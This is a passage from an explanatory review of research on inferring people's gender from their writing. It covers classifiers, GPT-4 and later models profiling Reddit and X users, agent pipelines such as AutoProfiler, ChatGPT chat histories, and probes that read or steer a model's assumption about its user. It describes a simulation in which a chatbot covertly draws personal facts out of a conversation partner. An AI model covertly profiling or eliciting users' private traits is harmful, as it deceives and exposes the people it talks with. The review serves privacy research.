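| Kucukyilmaz and colleagues, Turkish chat | Up to 3,000 words | 50% | 84% |

Accuracy rises with the amount of text, but not in every row, because the studies also differ in language, users sampled and amount of training data. Nguyen and colleagues annotated only about 3,000 users in all, while Burger and colleagues trained on 147,000. No row gives the accuracy for a single chat message of five or six words. The closest result is for Netlog posts, which are slightly longer.

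### People guessing from the same text

Burger and colleagues paid online workers to read all of a user's tweets and guess the user's gender, with five workers judging each of 18,380 users. Individual guesses were right 60.4% of the time and majority votes 65.7%, compared with 75.5% for the classifier. Among workers who judged at least 100 users, fewer than 5% were more accurate than the classifier.

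These workers did unusually badly. Flekova and colleagues drew their users from the same collection, and their judges, working individually, were right 75.7% of the time after seeing only 20 tweets per user. The researchers had removed non-English tweets, whereas about a third of the original users wrote mainly in other languages. They had also banned judges who twice got the gender wrong when the tweets stated it outright. The earlier result therefore partly reflects careless work and unfamiliar languages.

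In the online game that Nguyen and colleagues built, an average player guessed a Twitter user's gender correctly 71% of the time, and the researchers' classifier was right 69% of the time using the same 20 to 40 tweets. A majority vote over roughly 210 guesses per user was right 84% of the time, because the players' individual mistakes partly cancelled out. Flekova and colleagues found that accuracy jumped between one and three votes and barely improved after five.

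Some people remain hard to classify no matter how many readers vote. The players' majority vote misclassified 32 of the 200 Twitter users, and the classifier misclassified 62. They had 21 of these users in common, compared with about 10 expected if their errors were unrelated. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that more than a tenth of the users do not write in the way people associate with their gender, and doubt that a better program could classify them much more accurately from text alone.

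People and programs also make different mistakes. In the study by Flekova and colleagues, the majority vote of nine judges was right 85.8% of the time and the classifier 82.9%, but they disagreed about 13.6% of the users. A simple formula combining the two was right for 87.7%. The gain shows that readers and word counts each pick up clues the other misses.

### On a new platform

All the scores so far come from testing a classifier on the platform that supplied its training data. On another platform, each part of the calculation can be wrong, including the prior odds. Where the genders are equally common, three words that women use 1.5 times as often as men give a 77% chance that the writer is a woman. Where women are only a quarter of the users, the prior odds are 1 to 3, and the same three words give 53%. A classifier that still assumed equal numbers would be far too confident. Vasilev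 gives a similar warning about his own program, which he adjusted for the share of women among his labelled users.

The likelihood ratios can change too, and sometimes they reverse. In the data that Burger and colleagues collected from 2009, 70% of the users who typed ":)" were women, against 55% of the whole sample. *Language-independent Gender Prediction on Twitter* (Ljubešić, Fišer and Erjavec, 2017) found that men used more emoticons such as ":)" and women used more emoji among people tweeting in German, Italian, Dutch, French, Portuguese and Spanish. The earlier data covered different languages, but a likely reason for the change is that women had moved from emoticons to emoji faster than men. A classifier trained on the earlier data would have wrongly counted ":)" as evidence that one of these later users was a woman.

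Vocabulary also varies by place and changes quickly. Netlog users wrote "wrm" for "waarom" ("why") and "w8" for "wacht" ("wait"), and a classifier gains nothing from a word that wasn't in its training data. Peersman and colleagues expected to have to retrain their classifier constantly to keep up with changes in teenagers' language.

Ljubešić and colleagues measured the loss in an extreme case by training on one language and testing on another. Their 16,156 users had at least 100 tweets each and about 2,800 on average, and annotators had judged gender from names, self-descriptions and profile pictures. Classifiers that counted runs of five characters had an average weighted F1 of 0.78 when trained and tested on the same language. Across languages the average fell to 0.58, which was still better than the 0.35 to 0.51 from always guessing the larger group, perhaps because links, hashtags and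 emoji look alike in every language. Results within a language were best for Portuguese and Spanish, which had the most users and whose speakers often mark their own gender in the grammar. For example, a Portuguese woman says "obrigada" for "thank you" and a man says "obrigado".

The researchers also tried 51 features that do not depend on language. These scored lower within a language, at 0.68, but fell only to 0.64 in a new one. Most of these features do not come from the text, such as the time of posting, the number of followers, the type of phone and the colour of the profile background. Only a handful concern punctuation, so the set would be little help with a bare chat log.

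A classifier should lose less accuracy when moved between two English-language sites than when moved to another language, since most words stay the same, but a change of topic can still mislead it. Vasilev ran his classifier on 10,000 comments from each of 15 Reddit forums without knowing the commenters' gender. It labelled more than 60% of comments as women's in each of five forums aimed at women, such as one for makeup, and 12% in a forum about investing. These figures are plausible, but a classifier that had only learned to associate makeup with women and money with men would produce them too. Without gender labels, nobody can tell how many of the women who write about investing it counted as men.

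Burger and colleagues planned to test their Twitter classifier on chat, but left this for later work. Classifiers trained on Twitch chat predict the streamer's gender, so they don't show how well a chat user's gender can be inferred. The nearest evidence for an unknown chat user is the Netlog result, about 73% from one post, and that classifier was trained on posts from the same site, period and dialects as the ones it was tested on.

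## Tests of language models on public posts

Researchers can test a general-purpose language model on text from any site without the new labels a classifier would need for training. Staab and colleagues published the first broad test in 2023, and most later tests copy its method or compare results with it. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, correctly identified the sex of Reddit users 97.8% of the time. In other tests, some on newer models, accuracy has been as low as 68%. Most of the difference comes from how much each person had written, who supplied the labels, and which people the researchers left out.

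### Guessing from Reddit profiles

The researchers took comments that Reddit users posted between 2012 and early 2016 in 381 forums likely to reveal personal facts. They grouped the comments by user and assembled 520 profiles with 5,814 comments in all, about 11 each. Most profiles had no more than about 500 words. Two of the researchers read every profile and recorded whatever they could tell about the user's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. This took about 112 hours.

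A program inserted each user's comments into a fixed prompt that asked the model to reason step by step and then give its three best guesses for each fact. The prompt included the dates of the comments but not the names of the forums, which the readers had seen. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the models rarely refused. Running GPT-4 on all 520 profiles took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20.

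Across the eight facts, GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex, which had only two options, at 97.8%, and worst on income, at 62.5%. Larger models did better. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 was right 51% of the time and the largest 66%.

A model might score well because it had memorised the comments during training. To check, the researchers gave the models the openings of 720 longer comments and asked for the rest. The models did not reproduce the remaining text, apart from a few well-known jokes, web links and similar stock text. The check left out Anthropic's models, to which the researchers had only limited access.

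### What the 97.8% covers

GPT-4's 97.8% accuracy on sex covers only 279 of the 520 profiles. The two readers recorded a sex for 311 profiles and rated their certainty in each label from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the models only on the 279 labels rated 3 ("quite certain") or higher, and GPT-4 got about 273 of them right.

Nobody knows the sex of the other 241 users, so GPT-4's accuracy on them can't be measured. If it had been right for half of them, it would have been right for about 76% of all 520 users. If it had been right for 70% of them, the total would have been 85%. Either figure may be closer to the accuracy GPT-4 would have on every profile in the collection.

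The remaining profiles were also mostly easy to label. The readers rated how hard each label was to work out, again from 1 to 5. At level 1 the writer states the fact outright. At level 2 it follows directly from something the writer mentions. The guidelines' example is a comment about a wife and a second child on the way. These two levels account for 226 of the 279 sex labels, or 81%. Only three were at level 4, where a reader would typically need a search engine. The paper's invented example for that level is a comment by someone who had to do "RS" in Switzerland before university. RS is basic military training, which is compulsory only for men.

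Easy labels can be wrong even when the reader is certain. For example, if a woman mentions her wife, the reader and GPT-4 may both take her for a man, and the test would count GPT-4's guess as correct.

The choice of forums narrowed the sample further. The researchers asked GPT-4 to suggest forums whose users tend to share a given trait, then pruned the list by hand. The final list includes forums for beards, breastfeeding and men's fashion, where people write about their own bodies and family roles far more than they would in a programming forum. The labellers were also told that the goal was to collect profiles containing personal information, so users who revealed none may not be among the 520.

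Staab and colleagues checked how reliable their labels were by having a second reader label about a quarter of the profiles. Where both readers were at least quite certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels. GPT-4's first guess was right on 92.7% of those 222, compared with 85.5% of the full set. These figures cover all eight facts, not just sex. Some of GPT-4's apparent errors were probably a reader's mistakes. Leaving out disputed labels raises the score by removing such mistakes, but also by removing people who are hard to label.

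The finding is still not trivial, because even if 80% of the 279 had been men, always answering "man" would have been right only 80% of the time. The result shows that when a careful reader can tell a writer's sex from a short profile, GPT-4 almost always can too. Measuring how often it can tell the sex of an arbitrary user would require labels that do not depend on a reader's judgment.

### GPT-4 on other labels

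Staab and colleagues ran such a test in the same paper. They used training data from the 2018 PAN contest, whose organisers had supplied the gender labels. They selected 1,900 English-speaking users, the same number as in the contest's test set, and asked GPT-4 for each user's gender. It was right for 1,715 of them, or 90.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

GPT-4 beat specialised classifiers without seeing any labelled examples. The contest's best text-only entry scored 82.21% after training on 3,000 labelled users. The comparison is loose because the 1,900 people were not the ones in the official test, but an eight-point gap is much larger than chance would produce with samples of this size.

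GPT-4 misjudged the gender of about one PAN user in 10, compared with one person in 46 on Reddit, an error rate more than four times as high. It did worse even though the PAN users supplied more text. Even at ten words a tweet, 100 tweets come to 1,000 words, about twice as much as most of the Reddit profiles contained. The most likely reason is that nobody had removed the people whose gender was hard to infer from the PAN data. Tweets may also contain fewer remarks about the writer's life than comments in a parenting forum.

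A weaker model did almost as well at matching self-reported gender. *Language Models Model Us* (eggsyntax, 2024), an informal test posted on the forum LessWrong, used GPT-3.5 on essays from OkCupid dating profiles, averaging 300 words per person. The model matched the gender on the profile 86% of the time, against about 50% for blind guessing. The test left out profiles with words that gave away the writer's gender, which lowered accuracy by only about two points. Dating profiles make the task easier because people describe themselves in them. On essays that students had written on set topics, accuracy was 80%.

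Staab and colleagues got their lowest score for sex in a simulation that tested whether a chatbot could draw personal facts out of people during a friendly conversation. Trying this on real users would have been unethical, so GPT-4 played both parts. One copy chatted while secretly trying to work out the other's location, age and sex. The other copy played one of 20 invented people and was told not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the first copy was right about sex 67.9% of the time, location 60.3% and age 49.6%.

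In one published log, the questioner correctly guessed the gender of an invented user, a 31-year-old male software engineer in Zurich, from thin evidence. The user mentioned clearing snow from the driveway, and the questioner privately noted this as a possible sign of a man because men commonly do that job in several cultures. It later noted the word "mate" as another hint. A woman who shovelled snow and said "mate" would have led it to write the same notes.

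It is hard to know how well the 67.9% figure applies to real conversations. The invented people's messages followed GPT-4's patterns for how men and women write, which should make their gender easier for another copy of GPT-4 to infer. But the characters were also trying to hide who they were, and most people chatting with a bot are not. The 224 conversations also involved only 20 characters, so they provide much less information than 224 conversations with different people would.

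### Newer models, from one post to hundreds

Three papers have since tested newer models on very different amounts of text. *The Neighborhood*, a 2026 conference paper by Yu, Símon and Wilson, used the least. The researchers needed a profiler for a study of how people react when a model profiles them, so they first compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that they trained further on labelled posts. Each model had to answer "male" or "female" from a single Reddit post.

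The labels came from RedDust, a collection of more than 300,000 Reddit users. *SPARC* (Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports that RedDust's makers found the labels by searching for phrases in which people disclose facts about themselves. GPT-4o was right about gender for 76% of 100 posts, and RoBERTa for 72% of about 700. This gap is weak evidence that GPT-4o is better, because with only 100 posts its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 83%. On age, with five groups to choose from, GPT-4o scored 41% and RoBERTa 66%.

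Yu and colleagues report no majority baseline, the score from always guessing the more common gender. This omission matters on Reddit, where men wrote about 79% of single comments in Vasilev's data. If the 100 posts had a similar mix, always answering "male" would have done slightly better than GPT-4o. The researchers also don't mention removing posts in which the writer states their gender, and any such posts would have raised the scores. The result is consistent with the earlier finding that a single post is weak evidence, but the test was too small and too loosely controlled to add much precision.

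Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, tested six models, including GPT-5, on about 500 words per person. The text came from SynthPAI, a public benchmark of Reddit-style comments that language models wrote in the character of 300 invented people, about 26 comments each. The researchers compared a direct request in the style of Staab and colleagues with their own system, AutoProfiler, in which one copy of a model plans, a second fetches posts, a third extracts personal details, and a fourth resolves contradictions between those details.

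| Model | Direct request, sex | AutoProfiler, sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3 | 91.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen 2 | 88.3% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3 | 82.0% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 76.6% | 85.6% |

Scores on identical text differed by more than 16 points depending on the model. However, GPT-5 scored only 0.4 points higher than GPT-4 with a direct request and 2 points higher with AutoProfiler. The sample is probably too small to distinguish these two models. All ten scores for the five older models correspond to whole numbers of people out of 111, which suggests that the test scored sex for only about 111 of the 300 invented people. Each person would then change a score by almost a full point.

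If so, SynthPAI has the same gap as the Reddit profiles, because most of its people have no scored label for sex. Another weakness is that a model writing as "a 45-year-old woman" draws on learned patterns in how such women write, which another model with similar training may recognise more easily than a real woman's writing. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark differs considerably from real data. They also warn that GPT-5 may have been trained on their Twitter data, and the same could be true of SynthPAI, which has been public since 2024.

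*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, September 2026) compares methods that all run on GPT-4o, testing them on real people with long Reddit histories. The data come from PANDORA, a collection of Reddit histories from users who had displayed facts such as age and gender in their flair, the short tag beside a username. The researchers kept users whose flair was consistent over time and deleted comments that stated the writer's age or sex outright. That left 208 people and 93,591 comments, an average of 450 comments per person.

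GraphProfiler first has the model read each post separately and pick out people, jobs, places and habits and the relations between them. It joins these into a network that links each element to the posts that mention it. To guess someone's sex, the model searches the network for relevant parts and cites the ones it uses. The aim was to show which posts reveal personal information, with some loss of accuracy. GraphProfiler was right about sex for 88.5% of users, compared with 93.8% for a direct request containing the person's whole history and 64.4% for AutoProfiler.

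AutoProfiler and GraphProfiler scored lower for different reasons. AutoProfiler often failed on long histories and answered for only 144 of the 208 people. The direct request failed on seven people whose histories were too long for GPT-4o to process at once. The published percentages are consistent with counting missing answers as errors. If so, AutoProfiler was right for about 93% of the people it finished, and the direct request for about 97%. GraphProfiler answered for everyone, so wrong answers alone explain its 88.5% score.

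This test is the best evidence that a language model can infer real people's gender with over 90% accuracy when no one has selected the easy cases. Users stated their own gender, and the most obvious clues were removed from the text. Subtler clues, such as a mention of a husband, probably remain. The sample includes only people willing to display their gender beside their username, and they may also give more clues to it in their posts.

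Khan and colleagues also measured how the evidence is spread through a person's posts. For sex, GraphProfiler typically cited about 3% of a user's posts. They took 30 users whose age and sex it had guessed correctly, deleted the cited posts and ran the method again. After this, 73.3% of the guesses were still right, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of posts at random. So a few posts contain much of the evidence, but the other posts often contain enough to replace them. The method is also somewhat unstable, since deleting a few random posts made about one in eight correct guesses wrong.

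### Why the scores run from 68% to 98%

The 3% figure helps explain why one post is so much harder than a full history, since a post picked at random will usually be one of the other 97%. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) turned single comments from the same PANDORA collection into document embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts, and trained simple classifiers on them. Gender was the easiest of seven traits to predict, but macro F1 was only about 0.25 higher than the score from always guessing the larger group. With equal numbers of women and men, that would be a macro F1 of about 0.59, where a perfect score is 1. Even this result is somewhat inflated, because they had searched for promising combinations of forum and trait before the final run.

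The highest scores can reflect information other than the posts. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 263 users of X, formerly Twitter, giving it more information at each step. With only the username and display name, GPT-5 was right about gender 94% of the time, compared with about 56% for always guessing male. Adding the self-description changed nothing, and adding three tweets raised accuracy to 97%. Adding the profile picture, with GPT-4o used for that step, raised it to 98%. However, the annotators had also used first names, along with pronouns and selfies, to label the users' gender, and had dropped anyone who remained ambiguous, so GPT-5 was partly relying on the same clue that had determined the correct answers.

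The table lists the tests from lowest score to highest. For Khan and colleagues, it gives the score from the direct request, which is closest to what the other studies did.

| Test | Model | Source of the label | Text per person | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues, simulated chats | GPT-4 | Invented character | One conversation | 67.9% |
| Yu and colleagues, Reddit | GPT-4o | Writer's own statement | One post | 76% |
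| eggsyntax, dating profiles | GPT-3.5 | Writer's own profile | About 300 words | 86% |
| Staab and colleagues, PAN 2018 | GPT-4 | Contest organisers | 100 tweets | 90.2% |
| Du and colleagues, SynthPAI | GPT-5 | Invented character | About 500 words | 93.2% |
| Khan and colleagues, PANDORA | GPT-4o | Writer's own flair | About 450 comments | 93.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, X | GPT-5 | Names, pronouns and selfies; unclear cases dropped | Name, self-description, three tweets | 97% |
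| Staab and colleagues, Reddit | GPT-4 | Readers of the text; unclear cases dropped | Mostly under 500 words | 97.8% |

Among real people who reported their own gender or were labelled by the contest organisers, accuracy rises steadily with the amount of text, from 76% for one post to about 94% for 450 comments. The models differ between rows, so the size of each increase is approximate, but the trend matches the one for trained classifiers. The two highest scores do not fit this trend, since both come from much less text than 450 comments. In both studies the researchers had excluded people whose gender they could not tell, and in one of them names also helped. By the trend, a model should be 85% to 90% accurate on 500 words from an unselected writer, roughly ten points below the figure for Reddit profiles.

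Subject matter also has an effect, and it is harder to separate from gender. Tsaprazlis and colleagues studied podcast transcripts rather than posts, but their design controls for topic better than any of the tests above. They gave a model about 200 words from one speaker and a sample from another, and asked how likely the two were to be of the same sex. The labels came from software that judges sex from the voice. The researchers report the error rate at the point where false matches and missed matches are equally common, so random guessing would give 50%. GPT-5-mini's error rate was 37.7% when the two samples came from different episodes and 43.7% when they came from the same episode, where the speakers were discussing much the same things. Llama 3.3's error rate was about 42% in both cases.

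Comparing two people is harder than classifying one, because a mistake about only one of them makes the comparison wrong. If a model guessed each speaker's sex separately and was right 75% of the time, it would compare two speakers correctly about 62% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). GPT-5-mini's error rate across episodes therefore corresponds to roughly 75% accuracy for one speaker, and its error rate within an episode to about 68%. This conversion is rough, but it suggests that, at least for GPT-5-mini, some of the apparent difference in how women and men speak is a difference in what they talk about on podcasts.

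GPT-5 is the newest model in these tests, and stronger ones have appeared since. A newer model has little room to improve on 97.8% for the 279 Reddit users whom readers found easy. It might do better on the 241 others, but the existing labels cannot show that, and only the writers themselves could supply the missing ones.

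## A test on real chatbot histories whose authors' gender is known

Zaman and Garimella paid ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to upload their complete ChatGPT histories up to February 2026. They recruited the users through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks, and the users reported their own gender, age and country. The researchers excluded people who had sent ten messages or fewer. They did not exclude anyone for being hard to classify, whereas the Reddit test on which GPT-4 scored 97.8% did. The final sample had 1,057 people, 697 men and 360 women.

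The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They gave it the first 5% of each person's messages, then the first 10%, and so on up to the full history, leaving out ChatGPT's replies. At each step they asked it for two or three sentences of reasoning and then an answer of "Male" or "Female". They used separate prompts to ask for the person's age group and country.

### What the filter took out

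Before making any guesses, the same model read every message and flagged those in which people stated their own age, gender, religion or background, such as "I am a single mom of two." The paper gives two accounts of the next step. In one, the researchers excluded everyone who had a flagged message, and in the other, they deleted only the flagged messages.

The second account fits the numbers better. Zaman and Hoque (2026, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*) studied health information in the same donors' histories. They dropped only people with very short histories and were left with the same 1,057. In about 15,000 of these people's conversations, the main health-related disclosure was the writer's age, gender or occupation, because people often give such details when they ask about symptoms or exercise. If one such statement had been enough to exclude its writer, the sample would have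 shrunk well below 1,057.

Deleting explicit statements of gender removes very little text. Zaman and Garimella sorted all 1.24 million donated messages into 20 types of personal information. Gender was the best label for only about 1,160 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, while family life and relationships was the best label for about 17,000. The filter's instructions do not mention spouses or grammar, so indirect clues such as "my husband" or a Brazilian woman's "obrigada" (the feminine form of "thank you") could have stayed in. The scores therefore measure what a model can infer without the plainest statements of gender, but probably with some strong clues still present.

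### Half of the women

Given full histories, the model identified 89% of the men and 50% of the women. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Model answered "Female" | Model answered "Male" | No usable answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 181 | 165 | 14 | 360 |
| Men | 56 | 623 | 18 | 697 |

The model was right for 804 of the 1,057 people, or 76.1%. Always guessing "man" would have been right for 697, or 65.9%. The difference of 107 people is the 181 women the model identified correctly, minus the 56 men it called women and the 18 men for whom it gave no usable answer. That difference is far larger than chance would produce. Balanced accuracy was 70%.

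The model was right 76% of the time when it answered "Female" and 79% of the time when it answered "Male", so its precision was similar for both genders. But it answered "Male" too often, for 77% of the people who got a usable answer, although only 66% of the sample were men.

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported much better results, with a weighted F1 of 0.90 for gender and 26% of the women misclassified as men. The revised version, from November 2026, reported a weighted F1 of 0.76 and 46% of the women misclassified as men.

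Always guessing the majority gender gave a weighted F1 of 0.52. Zaman and Garimella also trained a conventional classifier on the same histories, using 10,000 words and word pairs along with measures of style, topic and sentiment. It scored 0.64. This comparison probably makes the language model look better than it should, because the classifier was trained on only about 850 people in each round, compared with the 147,000 that Burger and colleagues used for Twitter. Some of its features, such as a readability formula that yields an American school grade, also suit English better than Portuguese or Hindi.

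The model did better on country, with a weighted F1 of 0.86 against a baseline of 0.26, and worse on age, with 0.51 against 0.23. Its errors on these questions also tended towards a typical user. It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group, and 91% of its guesses outside the study's four countries were the United States or the United Kingdom.

An accuracy of 76% is well below the 93.8% that GPT-4o reached on long Reddit histories in Khan and colleagues' test, where the writers had also stated their own gender. One possible reason is that GPT-4o is a stronger model. Zaman and Garimella compared four downloadable models on 100 predictions each, and accuracy on gender rose with size, from 62% for the smallest to 76% for Llama-3.3-70B, so a stronger model might do better still. Another possible reason is the text, since a request to fix a spreadsheet reveals less about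 the writer's life than a comment in a relationship forum. The two studies used different models and different groups of writers, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

### Why more text adds so little

Accuracy barely rose as the model read more of each history:

| Part of the history | Accuracy | Women identified | Men identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 72.8% | 42% at most | 89% at least |
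| First 25% | 74.9% | 46% | 90% |
| First 50% | 76.4% | 51% | 90% |
| All of it | 76.1% | 50% | 89% |

The recall figures in the first row, which are limits calculated from the published F1 scores, show that almost all the improvement was in identifying women. The model seems to have labelled people as men unless something in the text suggested otherwise. If so, a man whose messages reveal nothing about his gender would be correctly identified at the first step, and reading more of his messages could not improve the result. A woman would be identified only once a suitable clue appeared, and for about half of the women none did.

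The curve also flattens because, as with tweets, people keep repeating the same clues.

The first 5% of a history is also a good deal of text. According to Zaman and Hoque, the median donor had sent 427 messages, so 5% is about 21 messages, or roughly four conversations. It is about 8 messages for a donor at the 25th percentile by message count and about 60 for one at the 75th. These counts include the messages that the filter later deleted. They give only a rough idea of the number of words, because a message to a chatbot may be a single line or a pasted essay. The test therefore cannot show how well the model would do with one short message, and the 72.8% is not an estimate of that.

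Zaman and Garimella also measured how early the model settled on the right answer. For each person, they looked for the smallest share of the history at which the guess was right and stayed right. The median was 5% of the history for men, the lowest value the test allowed, and 20% for women.

These medians leave out the people the model still had wrong at the end. The paper does not say so, but its averages fit only this reading. Men needed 21.1% of their history on average and women 36.7%, and these combine to the overall average of 24.6% if the group is the 623 men and 181 women whose gender the model's final guess got right. A median of 5% across those 804 people means that the model had settled on the right answer within the first 5% of the history for at least 402 people, or 38% of the full sample. The median of 20% for women means that it had done so within the first fifth for about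 one in four of all the women in the sample.

### Why the errors fall on women

To find out why the model misread so many women, the researchers studied its written reasoning for 200 of its gender guesses. The model repeatedly gave questions about programming, Linux, networking, finance, cybersecurity or business plans as reasons to answer "Male", and care, family and personal reflection as reasons to answer "Female". The researchers conclude that the errors are concentrated among women in technical fields.

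The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. As the researchers acknowledge, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. The survey of the full sample did not ask about occupation, so "technical" describes what the women asked ChatGPT about, not their jobs. If the model defaults to guessing that users are men, it would also have misclassified women who asked only neutral questions. Distinguishing a stereotype from a default requires changing one clue while keeping the rest of the text the same, as some experiments do.

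The associations have some basis as averages. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) classified 202,590 conversations from the wider group of 1,252 donors in *How People Use ChatGPT*. Programming, finance and current affairs leaned towards men, and health and job-seeking leaned towards women. Only two gender differences in subject matter or purpose remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Women in India used ChatGPT for coursework more than men did (26% of conversations against 18%), and men in Brazil had more conversations about programming and technology than women did. The other differences may still be real, since a few very heavy users make the estimates uncertain. But a question about Linux is weaker evidence of a user's gender than the model's explanations imply.

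Zaman and Hoque found personal health information in 26.9% of women's conversations and 18.2% of men's. One such conversation therefore multiplies the odds that the writer is a woman by about 1.5, raising an even chance to 60%. Some of that gap may be due to country rather than gender. Brazilians disclosed health information in 33% of their conversations, compared with 18% or 19% in the other three countries, and Brazil was the only country where most donors were women.

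Country by itself would have been little help in guessing gender. Men made up 77% of the donors in India, 76% in Pakistan, 53% in Nigeria and 45% in Brazil. Guessing the more common gender in each country would have been right for 68% of the wider group, two percentage points better than always guessing "man".

### A weighted F1 of 0.88 with half the women missing

The usual score, weighted F1, can be misleading. From the ChatGPT histories of 212 Indian donors (174 men and 38 women), the model inferred gender with a weighted F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for the whole sample. But it identified only 20 of the 38 women, a recall of 53%.

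Recall for women hardly changed, though with so few women in the subgroup the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 69%. The model identified 97% of the men, up from 89%, and men made up 82% of the subgroup, up from 66% of the whole sample. Applying the subgroup's recall figures to the gender mix of the whole sample gives a weighted F1 of about 0.80, so about two thirds of the rise from 0.76 to 0.88 comes from the smaller share of women in the subgroup. Always guessing "man" in the subgroup would score 0.74.

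These donors also shared their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube watch histories, and the researchers ran the same test on each. The model identified 23 of the 38 women from Google searches, 22 from YouTube searches, 20 from ChatGPT histories and 18 from videos watched. Differences of two or three people are too small to rank the four sources, but the results suggest that chatbot histories reveal about as much about gender as the search records that advertisers have used for years.

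The researchers read through the model's errors on search histories, which match the pattern in the chats. The model tended to mistake women for men if they searched for motorcycles, whiskey or technical certifications, and men for women if they searched for romantic Bollywood songs or crafts.

### The same model as filter and guesser

Zaman and Garimella used Llama-3.3-70B both to filter out disclosures of gender and to guess gender from the remaining text. A stronger guesser, they argue, might have used disclosures that the filter missed. With one model in both roles, any clue the guesser uses comes from text that the same model had already classified as free of disclosure.

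Using the same model as filter and guesser controls for a difference in ability, but the tasks differed. The filter judged each message alone and looked for explicit statements. The guesser read many messages together and was asked about gender, so it could use a remark that had seemed harmless on its own. Zaman and Hoque also noticed that the model did not work on Nigerian languages such as Hausa, so it could have missed a stated gender in a Hausa message in both roles. A guesser that understood Hausa would have found it. It is safest to read the 76.1% as what one mid-sized open model can recover after one automated clean-up. That result bears on whether the law should treat such logs as anonymous.

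The result may not extend to people unlike the donors, who do paid online tasks, were willing to sell their chat histories, and were mostly under 35 (77%). The researchers describe them as more comfortable with technology and English than most people in their countries, and suggest that this may make them easier to classify. The women in this group could instead be harder to classify if they ask more technical questions than women elsewhere and the model associates such questions with men.

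Clickworker recorded gender only as male or female, and the prompt allowed only those two answers. A system that could also answer "unknown" might misgender fewer people.

### Other studies of real histories

In a small Japanese pilot, *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, Seki (2026) asked 15 paying ChatGPT users to have GPT-5.2 list what it knew and what it inferred about them, and to answer "Not applicable" where it could not tell. The slower, more deliberate version of the model offered no inference about gender for six of the 15 (40%), while Llama-3.3-70B, which had to choose, gave a usable answer for 97% of its users. Users rated at least seven of GPT-5.2's nine inferences 5 or 6 on a six-point scale of correctness. Nine answers are too few to measure accuracy well, and facts that users had stated were not removed from the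 conversations.

In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) used real chat histories to predict personality rather than gender. They collected 62,090 chats from 668 people, who were ChatGPT users in the United States and Britain according to Euronews' *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (2026). They trained RoBERTa, which Yu and colleagues had used on Reddit posts, to sort people into three levels of each trait, and scored it against a standard personality test. It beat random guessing in several cases but not all. They highlight extraversion, where accuracy was 44% better than the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline was one in three, that is about 48% accuracy. This gain suggests that the subject of a conversation matters a good deal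 to what a model can infer from it, as it seems to for gender.

A chatbot that remembers its users may not need to infer their gender. ChatGPT keeps notes on users that carry over from one conversation to the next. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash (2026) examined 2,050 of these notes from 80 people. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked, and 28% contained personal data as European law defines it. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT had also created 95% of 7,051 notes from the donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan without being asked. If a woman mentions her gender once while asking about a symptom, ChatGPT may save it in a note. A test that deletes such statements from the messages measures only what someone could learn from the messages that remain.

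## Experiments on the cues that change a model's guess

Llama-3.3-70B may have misclassified so many women in the ChatGPT histories as men because they asked technical questions, or because it guesses "male" by default. An experimenter can test which explanation is right by writing the messages, changing one feature and checking whether the guess changes.

A model's guess about a user's gender can show up in three places. The model may name a gender when asked. Its internal activity may differ between users who seem to be men and users who seem to be women, even if it never names a gender. Its ordinary replies may also change, which matters most to the user. A result about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

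### How a probe reads a guess

A probe is a small classifier that reads a trait, such as assumed user gender, from a model's internal activity. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on Llama-2-Chat, an early chatbot model from Meta. Their training data were conversations in which a language model played a user with a known trait. After each conversation they added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is". At that point every layer of the model holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which determine the next word. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

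score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Training sets the weights and b so that the score is positive for men and negative for women. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the user is a man, like the totals in naive Bayes. A score of 0 means a 50% chance, and a score of 2.75 means 94%.

The weights can also be used to change the model's state, which researchers call steering. Adding a multiple of the weights to the activations raises the score and pushes the model towards "male", and subtracting it pushes the model towards "female". Chen and colleagues steered Llama-2-Chat and got different replies to the same request. They also built a dashboard that displayed the readings during a chat and let people change them. When 19 people tried it, the gender readings were less accurate for women, whom the probes tended to classify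 as men.

An accurate probe does not prove that the model has formed an estimate of its user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier only on counts of words and short phrases in the same role-played conversations. It identified gender correctly 92% of the time, compared with 94% for the probe. The conversations were written to reveal the trait, so both classifiers could have relied on the same obvious words. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can neither establish nor rule out an internal estimate.

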